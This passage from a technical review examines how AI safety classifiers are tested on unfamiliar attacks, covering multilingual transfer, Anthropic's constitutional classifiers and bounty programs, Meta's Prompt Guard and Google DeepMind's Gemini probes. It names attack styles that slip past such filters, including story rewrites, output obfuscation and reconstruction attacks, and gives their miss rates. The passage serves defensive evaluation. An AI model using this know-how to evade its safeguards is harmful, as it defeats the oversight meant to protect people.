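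The results also depend on using a separate threshold for each language. On Jayavibhav, the threshold that gave about 1% false positives was 0.79 in English and between 0.73 and 0.75 in the other languages, because translated prompts are less similar to the stored English ones. Using the English threshold for translations would lower recall on them. But setting a threshold for each language requires harmless text in that language, so a report should state whether the developer used any.

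### Classifiers trained on several languages

*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) trained a classifier on a safety dataset translated into 13 languages, including English, and tested it on 11 others. It reports F1 scores but not false-positive rates. RedTeam-2K contains only harmful requests, so false positives are impossible and recall is F1 / (2 − F1). The table gives the implied recall for the larger version of the classifier, next to its F1 on Aegis 2.0, which mixes harmful and harmless text.

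| Language | Recall on RedTeam-2K | F1 on Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 71% | 0.852 |
| Slovenian | 71% | 0.844 |
| Galician | 70% | 0.837 |
| Javanese | 75% | 0.822 |
| Thai | 79% | 0.798 |
| Hausa | 78% | 0.783 |
| Icelandic | 69% | 0.780 |

In Thai and Hausa, recall on harmful requests is higher than in English, but F1 on the mixed dataset is lower. The classifier probably flags more text in these languages, both harmful and harmless. Averaging F1 over all six benchmarks partly hides this, because several contain only harmful requests, so extra flags raise F1 on them. The average drop from English to the 11 unseen languages is 1.6 points over all six benchmarks, but 3.9 points on Aegis.

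Bansal and Mishra also ran something close to the matched control. On Assamese, a classifier trained on Assamese had an average F1 of 0.847, compared with 0.839 for one trained on Hindi. On Sindhi, a classifier trained on Sindhi had 0.856, compared with 0.861 for one trained on Hindi. The F1 scores differ by less than one point in both languages, which is good evidence that labels can transfer between related languages. However, both the training and test data were machine-translated, and some of the benchmarks again contain no harmless text.

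Training on a related language helped more for Indic languages than for East and Southeast Asian ones. On six Indic languages, training on Hindi gave an average F1 of 0.863, compared with 0.827 for Chinese. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, training on Chinese beat training on Hindi by less than one point. The amount of text in the training language in the base model's pretraining data may also matter. Across 15 Indic languages, training on Hindi gave 0.856, while training on Sindhi, a much less widely written language, gave 0.780.

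A developer should therefore treat closely related languages as sibling families. Holding out Marathi while keeping Hindi in training is an easy test, and holding out all Indic languages is a harder one. The base model Bansal and Mishra used was pretrained on text in all 100 languages their classifier is meant to support, so their results don't cover languages outside that set.

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on English and ten Indic languages and tested it on six more. F1 on user prompts averaged 0.88 in the training languages and ranged from 0.75 (Konkani) to 0.84 (Nepali) in the unseen ones. For jailbreaks alone, F1 averaged 0.92 in the training languages and ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 in the unseen ones. Konkani had the lowest score on user prompts although its close relative Marathi was a training language, so relatedness doesn't guarantee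 good transfer. Poor translation into Konkani could also have lowered the score.

The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 0.00% on XSTest, but its other figures suggest a labelling error. It gives accuracies of 58.67% overall, 58.57% on unsafe prompts and 100% on safe ones. With XSTest's 450 prompts, those figures are possible only if 449 were labelled unsafe and one safe. The classifier flagged 263 prompts. The standard XSTest set has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, so if the paper used that set, the classifier wrongly flagged at least 63 safe prompts, or 25% of them.

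A very low false-positive rate can also mean that a classifier flags almost nothing in a language. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma 2B, a guard model from Google, had no false positives in Burmese but an F1 of only 0.031, which implies recall of about 1.6%.

### Prompts that mix languages

Many people switch languages within a message or write a language in a script other than its usual one. Guard models vary widely in how well they classify such text. On a set of harmful prompts that mix languages, Bansal and Mishra measured an F1 of 0.92 for their larger classifier, 0.77 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.53 for DuoGuard, a small multilingual guard.

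Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, found no loss from mixing in a commissioned test of a commercial classifier for scams, bullying and similar harms.

| Text | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6% | 1.3% |
| Ukrainian, written directly | 92.6% | 4.3% |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Surzhyk, a Ukrainian–Russian mixed variety | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Switching between Ukrainian and Russian | 95.2% | 0.0% |
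| Switching between Ukrainian and English | 100% | 2.3% |
| Ukrainian in Latin script | 97.6% | 0.0% |

The mixed and Latin-script groups have only 83 to 95 cases each, and language models wrote all the text, including the "directly written" Ukrainian. The classifier's training languages are unknown, so these results don't measure how much performance drops on held-out languages. They hint that translated harmless text can be too easy a test. In the directly written Ukrainian set, the classifier wrongly flagged seven of the 36 harmless messages made by minimally editing harmful ones, and no other harmless messages. It flagged none of the 12 minimally edited messages in the translated set, but 12 is too few to be sure of a difference.

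To test whether a classifier can handle mixed-language prompts, a developer can train it on both languages and hold out only the prompts that combine them. Good recall on those prompts wouldn't show that the classifier can handle a new language, just as good recall on pairs of known attack techniques wouldn't show that it can handle a new technique.

### Training on translated attacks

Many developers now translate their training data instead of relying on the base model. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes PolyGuardPrompts, a test set of 29,000 items, and a guard model trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. *PL-Guard* (2025), a paper on Polish safety tests, notes that PolyGuard relies heavily on machine translation.

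Joshi and colleagues provide the best evidence that translated training data helps. On multilingual benchmarks, an English-only guard averaged an F1 of 0.642, while a guard built on the same base model and trained on translations averaged 0.817. The second guard was also trained on far more data, so language coverage may not explain the whole improvement. The back-translation check and a translation-quality filter together raised the average of a later version by about one point.

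These averages mostly cover languages that were in training, but another experiment suggests that unseen languages benefit too. When the team expanded training from English and Hindi to include Arabic and Japanese, average F1 on prompts in 17 languages rose from 0.791 to 0.843. Arabic and Japanese would each have had to gain about 44 points to produce that rise on their own, so some of the 13 languages not used in training almost certainly improved too. Adding eight more languages to training raised the average by only one more point.

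Translating only the attacks is a mistake. An early version of HaloGuard trained this way learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The team then translated harmless prompts as well, but large differences remained. These are results for the larger of the two released models:

| Language group | Recall | False-positive rate |
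|---|---|---|
| English | 99.7% | 16.1% |
| European languages | 98.7% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 98.1% | 17.6% |
| Arabic | 97.4% | 17.8% |
| Hindi | 90.7% | 60.7% |
| Thai | 88.0% | 52.6% |

The paper labels the last two rows "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", but its overall averages match the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, which include only Hindi and Thai from those groups. Both languages were in the training data, so holding out languages can't explain the high false-positive rates. The paper attributes these rates to the small share of harmful examples in the two groups' training data (29% and 30%). But the share is even smaller for Arabic-script languages (28%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25%), which have much lower false-positive rates. Training a second version of the classifier without Hindi would show whether the translated Hindi data helped.

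Once every available language is in the training data, the developer can't measure a held-out gap for any of them and has no direct evidence of how the classifier will handle a new language. For example, if a classifier was trained on all 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a high score on that benchmark doesn't measure its performance on unseen languages. To get that evidence, the developer can first train an evaluation copy without a few unrelated languages in different scripts, test it on those languages, and then train the product version on everything. The developer can still test the product version on new payloads, native writing and language mixtures, but only the evaluation copy gives evidence about languages missing from the training data.

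## What Anthropic has reported about its classifiers

Anthropic has published two papers on the classifiers that guard its Claude models, and both include a fixed test on attacks held out of training. The January 2025 paper tested ways of transforming a prompt that were not in the training data, and the January 2026 paper tested attacks by people whose attacks were not in the training data. For both papers, Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the guarded models, so the fixed tests can be compared with live ones.

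### Training from written rules

Sharma and colleagues started from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules listing forbidden and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers obtaining, producing and delivering the most dangerous chemicals. The permitted list includes school chemistry and cleaning products. It also includes harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing, because the team wanted these classifiers to catch only one kind of danger.

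The training data came from four steps:

1. A language model without safety training wrote requests covering all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second model removed accidental refusals.
3. The team augmented the results with altered copies, some of which combined several changes or used a different system prompt.
4. It added a large pool of ordinary harmless text from contractors.

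Adding harmless examples generated from the permitted list improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already included ordinary harmless text. This is probably because a classifier trained without those examples gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions. The team then has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and more attacks score below it.

Anthropic also trained some versions of the classifiers on automated red-teaming data, which a language model produces by reading descriptions of known techniques and writing new attacks, often over several turns. Many attacks that seemed to succeed had produced harmful text that didn't answer the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. Anthropic therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with those of an unrestricted model. The classifiers in the held-out test used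 no automated red-teaming data, because the harmless examples written to balance it were too close to the forbidden categories. Their results are therefore evidence only about synthetic data and augmentation.

### The test on unfamiliar transformations

For the fixed test, the team combined building blocks into attacks, as Doumbouya and colleagues had done. The blocks came from published jailbreaks, internal red-teaming of earlier prototypes, and text transformations such as ciphers and translation. Each attack contained one of ten requests about chemical weapons. To exclude attacks that don't work, the team dropped every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from an unrestricted model.

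Some of these transformations were also used to augment the training data, so the team made a held-out subset of 5,681 attempts using only building blocks and transformations absent from that augmentation. The subset includes some entirely new jailbreaks and some designed specifically to get past classifiers.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its usual safety training but no classifiers, blocked 14% of the held-out attempts. With an input and an output classifier, both fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the system blocked more than 95%. Attack success fell from 86% to less than 5%, so the classifiers stopped at least 94% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. No single transformation got answers to all ten requests, although one could have done so even with an average block rate of 95%.

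This is strong evidence that the system can block many unfamiliar disguises, but it doesn't give a held-out gap, because the paper reports no matched control. The paper also describes the separation in terms of individual building blocks and transformations, so the training data could include ciphers similar to a held-out one. The ten requests fall under the same forbidden categories used to generate the training requests. The test is closest to the "new family" cell of the two-way split described earlier, with a new wrapper and a familiar kind of payload.

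The paper's margin of error of about 0.6 points assumes that all attempts are independent, so it is too narrow for claims about new requests or transformations.

The team graded complete answers, although in use the system stops an answer partway through. To see how much this mattered, the team examined 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. In 117 cases (1.17%), the text a user would have seen before the cut-off was already harmful. An implementation error in an earlier prototype had made this problem worse by letting through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer.

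The classifiers raised more false alarms on chemistry than on general conversations, so a chemist would be wrongly blocked much more often than the average user. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. On real chemistry conversations from WildChat, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model refused by itself. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test.

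### The output classifier had an easier test

The output classifier scored higher on the held-out attempts than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations.

First, the team held out ways of changing the prompt, which the output classifier does not receive. Suppose a customer uses a code that is new to the input classifier to ask the bookshop assistant who the murderer is, and the assistant replies in plain English. The output classifier still receives an ordinary sentence that gives away the ending.

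The second explanation comes from preliminary experiments, in which the held-out set seemed to contain more jailbreaks that damage the quality of the model's answers. The team's hypothesis, which is plausible, is that the output classifier is more likely to flag these poor answers.

The 95% figure therefore comes from two classifiers, only one of which was clearly tested on new material. It doesn't measure how well the output classifier handles answers disguised in unfamiliar ways. To measure that, a developer would hold out some ways of disguising answers from training and report recall for each classifier separately.

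### Did the held-out attacks influence the thresholds?

The system has two thresholds, one for each classifier. The team tried many pairs and rejected any that broke one of three limits on false positives:

- an increase of 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several turns
- a rate of 5% on WildChat conversations with a single turn
- an increase of 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, the set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

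It chose whichever remaining pair had the highest recall on "our jailbreaking dataset". The paper doesn't say whether that dataset included the held-out subset. If it did, the test wasn't fully blind, as the section on measuring the held-out gap explains.

Any resulting bias is probably small. With one classifier and a fixed false-positive limit, the held-out attacks would not affect the threshold. With two, they affect only how the permitted false alarms are divided between the input and output classifiers. Including the held-out attacks would probably favour the output classifier, since it did unusually well on them, and that division could be a poor choice against attacks that disguise the answer. A developer can avoid this bias by choosing the pair of thresholds on familiar attacks alone and saying so.

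### More data, larger models and more transformations

The team also tested what makes the classifiers more robust, comparing recall at fixed false-positive limits. It trained classifiers from models of five sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same data and settings. Recall rose consistently with model size. For the input classifier, the difference in recall between familiar and held-out attacks also shrank as size increased.

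Larger models may have learned more general signs of an attack, or they may simply have learned more ciphers and languages in pretraining. The gap could also have shrunk partly because recall on familiar attacks has little room to rise as it nears 100%. When the team held robustness constant, larger classifiers also generally had fewer false positives on the chemistry exam questions.

Training on more data improved recall substantially. Augmenting the data with more kinds of transformation also generally helped, in an experiment that used a quarter of the training data. This supports the common practice of training on many transformations. However, each added transformation also makes it more likely that the training data includes one related to a held-out transformation. A developer could separate the effect of variety from the effect of this similarity by adding ten transformations related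 to the held-out ones in one run and ten unrelated ones in another.

### Holding out the red teamers

The second paper describes a system that relies mainly on a probe. To train the probe, Cunningham and colleagues had to solve a labelling problem. Each label marks a whole conversation as harmful or harmless, but the probe scores every token, and a harmful conversation usually begins harmlessly. Training the probe to score every token in a harmful conversation as harmful would teach it to flag innocent openings.

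They made two changes. First, they averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a flag. Second, they weighted the training loss towards the positions where the averaged score z̄ was highest:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ),

where the sum runs over all positions s in the conversation, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weight is concentrated. If a conversation had only two positions, with scores of 3 and −3, the first would get 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost, but pays heavily for a confident alarm in a conversation that never becomes harmful.

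The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All the exchanges came from red teamers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers. This is a good precaution, but like splitting the LLMail-Inject data by team, it only ensures that the training and test data come from different people, who may still share strategies.

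With every classifier's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. It did better than a very small language-model classifier and almost as well as one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier gave the lowest attack success rate. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two language-model classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe and the Haiku classifier could each catch some attacks that the other missed.

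The combined score is a weighted average,

z = α × z₁ + (1 − α) × z₂,

and the team chose α for each pair of classifiers to minimise attack success on the test set itself. It also used these exchanges to compare loss functions, averaging windows and choices of layers. The red teamers were therefore absent from training but not from tuning. For α the damage is probably slight, because equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. The other comparisons make the 1.4% somewhat optimistic if they guided the design.

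A low attack success rate can also reflect weak attacks. In the first paper, only about 16% of a sample of red-team prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training. Many red teamers changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, so the answers no longer contained what the graders were looking for. If about 16% of the 7,000 exchanges could work, an attack success rate of 1.4% would mean about one working attack in eleven got through.

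Two further choices make the test easier for the classifier to pass. The team counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, even after harmful text had appeared, and noted that this may understate attack success. It also limited conversations to 20,000 tokens, so the result is only weak evidence of how the classifier handles very long attacks.

### Live attacks on four systems

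In a live test, people can see what gets blocked and change their approach. Anthropic's first public program invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions on a dangerous subject. About 183 participated actively and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

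That system refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable in a product. The 95% test came later and used different classifiers and a different constitution, so the two headline results are not measurements of the same system.

Cunningham and colleagues report four later campaigns, each with eight target questions. They count a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The vulnerability discovery rate is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities divided by the number of queries red teamers sent.

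| System | Model it guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

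In the production system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a Haiku classifier, and both determine the decision on that traffic. The paper compares the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the first paper. A closer comparison is with the team's own version of the older design, which had a refusal rate of only 0.073% in the paper's table.

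The production system's discovery rate is about a quarter of the older design's, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the new one would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time. There is fair evidence that reading the answer together with the prompt helps, but little evidence about which of the three newer systems is best. Both calculations treat queries as independent, but one person can send thousands, so the real uncertainty is greater.

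Other test conditions also changed between campaigns. The team replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics. These changes probably helped the attackers. The team also stopped charging queries against participants' credits, which could lower the discovery rate even if the classifier did not improve, since people may send more careless queries when each one is free. Participants sent the production system about 114 queries for each estimated hour of work. The guarded models also differed, though the team thinks this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

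The number of universal jailbreaks follows a similar pattern. On the older design, four attacks got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 self-reported hours. One attack did so on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none did on the production system. For the two classifiers in sequence, the bounty program produced no attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort. The results of a live test evidently depend on who is attacking and with what tools.

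### What the fixed tests missed

Further attacks on the older design revealed two weaknesses. In reconstruction attacks, the attacker scatters pieces of the harmful content through a longer text, and the model puts them together. In output obfuscation attacks, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so that nobody could understand it without the prompt.

The first paper's fixed test did not measure the second weakness. The output classifier had looked stronger than the input classifier on the held-out attempts, but those were new mainly in their prompts. Attackers then found ways to make the answers unfamiliar. Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier, which needed no special training. The team took the existing input classifier and had it keep reading as the model answered.

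These attacks often make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Under two attacks that combined both methods, it scored 49% and 32.3%. An attacker might therefore get past the classifier and still receive poor instructions. But the two attacks lowered the score by different amounts, so somebody may find another attack that lowers it less.

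Fixed and live results can't be converted into each other, because an attack success rate counts prompts, while the discovery rate counts strategies that work on most of the questions. Even one such strategy in 198,000 queries matters, since whoever finds it can reuse it or pass it on. The fixed test is better for comparing designs because every classifier faces the same attacks at the same false-positive rate. The combination of probe and Haiku classifier did best on the fixed test and also had the lowest discovery rate in live use, though with only one vulnerability found, the agreement could be luck. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting, and they recommend regular attacks by people.

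Automated attacks may be a harder test than human ones. In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic compares an automated red-teaming system with bounty programs that ran from April to September. Across eight questions and three generations of production classifiers for biological weapons, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

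The update includes no scores, so the best attacks may have obtained only partial answers. It also doesn't specify whether any one attack worked on all eight questions. But it is good evidence that a bounty program can leave stronger attacks undiscovered, and that a low human discovery rate reflects only what those participants found in the time they had. Anthropic also gave several early versions of its classifiers to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to attack before release, and used their findings to strengthen the system.

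The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month failure that no test of recall would have revealed, because the classifiers were switched off.

### Safeguards and self-assessment in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 models have stricter filters on some subjects. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a review of the system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that something like 5% of ordinary queries set off the model's safeguards. The filters cover biology, cybersecurity and frontier AI development, and flagged queries go to an older model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026) reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though it later got a normal answer.

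This is a very different trade-off from a 0.05% refusal rate, so a fair comparison of the two systems on held-out attacks would need to set both to the same false-positive rate. In cybersecurity, the labels are also harder to define. Because the same skill can serve a defender or an attacker, Anthropic trains its classifiers to separate four categories of use, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless. A test of unfamiliar misuse would need new examples of both defensive and offensive use.

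In October 2026 the company described another layer, called self-assessment. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* (2026), Claude reviews each conversation for safety right after answering. It notes the type of harm, the urgency and whether it refused. Users don't see the note, which marks conversations for later investigation but doesn't block anything, so a false alarm does less harm than it would in a filter that refuses requests.

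On Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, not recall on harmful conversations. Suppose people send 1,000 attacks from a new family and the expensive classifier flags 400. If self-assessment catches 78% of those, it catches 312. The reported figures don't show how many of the other 600 it catches, so its recall on the new family could be anywhere from 31% to 91%.

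The two systems might also miss the same attacks. A jailbreak that gets Claude to answer could also get it to judge the conversation harmless, since the same model reads the same text. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, especially when someone is trying to get past the safeguards. Measuring how often both systems miss an unfamiliar attack would require new jailbreaks that people had labelled independently of either system.

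## What other classifier developers have reported

Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, IBM, Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI and NVIDIA have published test results for their own classifiers. Most of them rely on public benchmarks, and only Google DeepMind names particular kinds of attack it left out of training. Anthropic's fixed tests, by contrast, held out prompt transformations and red teamers.

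### Three meanings of "unseen"

A developer who reports good results on "unseen attacks" may have tested on a public benchmark not used in training, new prompts that use attack strategies seen in training, or strategies absent from training.

A test shows how well the classifier handles new strategies only if those strategies were absent from the training data, so readers need to check what the developer removed from it.

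### Meta's separate test sets

Meta's Prompt Guard is a small input classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections. The model card for the first version, *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), is still unusually informative because it reports results on familiar and unfamiliar data side by side.

| Test set | Recall | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from the training datasets | 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.997 |
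| Injections from the training datasets | 99.5% | 0.8% | 1.000 |
| English jailbreaks from a separate dataset | 97.5% | 3.9% | 0.975 |
| The separate dataset, machine-translated | 91.5% | 5.3% | 0.959 |
| Injections hidden in documents, from a separate dataset | 71.4% | 1.0% | 0.966 |

Recall on English jailbreaks is only 2.4 points lower on the separate dataset, but the false-positive rate is almost ten times as high. If Meta had raised the threshold to bring false positives back to 0.4%, recall would have dropped further.

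The model card for Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the second version, suggests how large that drop can be. Meta tested both versions on a private benchmark built from datasets it had not used in training.

| Classifier | AUC, English | Recall at 1% false positives, English | AUC, several languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 |
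| Prompt Guard 2, smaller model | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 |

(*LlamaFirewall* gives the larger model's English AUC as 0.98, probably a misprint.) The first version's AUC was almost as high as the second's, yet it missed nearly four-fifths of attacks at the stricter threshold. Meta attributes the second version's improvement to a new training penalty for extreme confidence that a prompt is harmless.

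Meta writes that the benchmark tests "previously unseen attack types". This is the strongest possible claim, and the published evidence doesn't establish it. Meta doesn't list the attack types in either the training data or the benchmark. It also describes Prompt Guard 2 as a detector of explicit, known attack patterns, and attributes the high recall to prompts similar to known injections getting the highest scores, even on new datasets. The result is good evidence that the classifier recognises known patterns in new data, but the classifier could miss an attack that never tries to override the model's instructions.

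The multilingual test has a similar limit, because it doesn't hold out language. Its prompts are machine-translated from the English test set, but Meta also trained the larger model on attacks in other languages. The smaller model's performance drops more on the translated prompts because its base model had no multilingual pretraining. Meta reports only AUC for the multilingual set, and AUC can be high even when recall at 1% false positives is low, as it was for the first version in English (AUC 0.987).

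Meta doesn't publish rivals' scores on this benchmark because it built the set to be unfamiliar to its own classifier. That is sensible, since a rival may have trained on the same datasets. Instead, Meta compares products on AgentDojo, the public benchmark of simulated assistants. With each detector's threshold set so that the assistant lost 3% of its usefulness, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model prevented 81.2% of attacks and ProtectAI's detector prevented 22.2%. However, the recorded attacks all used one style of injection, presenting the malicious text as important instructions. *LlamaFirewall* warns that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against more varied attacks.

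The same paper describes AlignmentCheck, which uses a general language model to judge whether an assistant's latest action still serves the user's request. Meta did not fine-tune the model for this, so there are no labelled training attacks that test attacks could resemble. With Llama 4 Maverick, AlignmentCheck reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 2.9%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%, a much larger drop than with Prompt Guard in the same experiment.

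### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included short attacks and 41 multi-turn attacks. The researchers held out very long prompts, attacks in public jailbreak wrappers and attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

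The table compares the team's selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team prompted to act as a classifier but did not train for the task.

| Test set | In the probe's training? | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | Yes | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | No | 3.0% | 6.1% |
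| Short attacks in public jailbreak wrappers | No | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Short attacks rewritten as stories | No | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes, from another product | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | Yes | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations over several turns | Yes | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long coding prompts | No | 1.2% | 0.7% |

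The wrapped attacks and the stories both start from short attacks, so most of the difference between those rows comes from the wrapper. Public jailbreak wrappers made the attacks easier for the probe to catch, even though it had not been trained on them. Rewriting the attacks as stories multiplied the share it missed by five. Averaging the two sets would hide this difference, and a developer who tested only on public jailbreaks would conclude that unfamiliar wrappers are no problem.

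Unfamiliarity probably explains only part of the difficulty of detecting stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no task-specific training on any of these attacks, also missed more than twice as many stories as plain requests, so stories are evidently harder to detect in themselves. The team ran no matched control for the stories.

For long prompts, the team did run something close to a matched control by training an attention probe both with and without them. The probe missed 87.9% of the attacks hidden in long prompts when trained without long prompts and 1.3% when trained with them, a held-out gap of about 87 points. However, the thresholds were not equally strict in practice. The probe trained without long prompts flagged none of the long harmless prompts, while the other flagged 1.2%.

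An attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can drown out a short malicious request. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result:

score = the largest value, over all windows, of Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ,

where vⱼ is the score at token j, αⱼ is its weight, and both sums run over the ten tokens in the window. (The full probe combines ten such calculations.) This probe missed only 3.0% of the long attacks, although it trained on short prompts alone. Training on long prompts had cost 22 times as much. Taking the highest score carries its own risk, because a longer text gives more chances for a false alarm. One variant that relied on single tokens instead of windows flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

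A better design almost closed a large performance gap on held-out attacks without new training data. But these attacks were ordinary cyberattack requests hidden in surrounding code, so they tested a new format rather than a new strategy.

The paper also shows how easily attacks can overlap with training data. The team compared the long attacks with the short training prompts and found that 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks contained a request from the training data. They removed these attacks, leaving 436.

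It is unclear how strictly the team kept the held-out attacks out of tuning and model selection. The main text describes validation data without long prompts, jailbreaks or stories, but an appendix lists validation examples of all three. If the team used those examples to set thresholds or pick the best of its 100 training runs for each design, the held-out scores are somewhat too favorable. Some test sets are also small. The percentages for harmless security conversations are consistent with a set of 61, in which case the probe's 11.5% would be seven conversations. The prompts are private. These are research results, although Kramár and colleagues write that the findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

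### Guard models and public benchmarks

The other developers mostly compare guard models on public datasets. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's guard, which labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. In strict mode, controversial text counts as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts as safe. These are F1 scores for the largest model on English prompts:

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode | Better of the two |
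|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.914 | 0.760 | 0.914 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.688 | 0.813 | 0.813 |
| ToxicChat | 0.689 | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 0.862 | 0.863 | 0.900 |

Qwen3Guard's headline average of 0.900 is based on the better of its two modes for each benchmark. The best rival, PolyGuard, averaged 0.870 without such a choice. Qwen3Guard would have averaged slightly less than PolyGuard in either mode alone.

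The Qwen Team reasonably argues for two modes because datasets disagree about what counts as harmful, and a company that knows its own policy can choose the mode that fits. But the company has to choose before it knows which attacks will arrive, so the single-mode averages are a fairer estimate of performance on new data. Choosing the mode here has the same effect as tuning a threshold on the test set.

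Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and others generated by language models from example prompts. The report describes no held-out attack strategy, and its account of data collection mentions no check for overlap with the benchmarks. Qwen3Guard scored a perfect F1 on HarmBench in strict mode, which means it flagged every request in the set. Those requests are all harmful, so the score doesn't measure false positives.

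Alibaba also built two test sets. The first contains reasoning written by language models. Qwen3Guard's F1 on it was 0.840, compared with 0.714 for WildGuard, the Allen Institute's guard, but these were new examples of a type of text that Alibaba had included in Qwen3Guard's training data. The second covers politically sensitive topics in Chinese. Qwen3Guard scored 0.886 on the prompts and the best rival scored 0.483, but Alibaba wrote the policy and trained Qwen3Guard to follow it. The other guards' low scores may be due to different rules as much as to an inability to handle new material.

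The Allen Institute's *WildGuard* (2024) describes a guard model with its own training and test sets, and reports results on ten public benchmarks. The test set concentrates on disguised attacks, so it is harder than a list of plain requests. But it comes from the same project as the training data, so it is best treated as a test on new prompts from a familiar source. Alibaba's Qwen Team measured WildGuard's F1 at 0.889 on the WildGuard test set and 0.721 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The team found WildGuard too restrictive for the OpenAI dataset's rules, so the drop isn't mainly a failure to catch new attacks.

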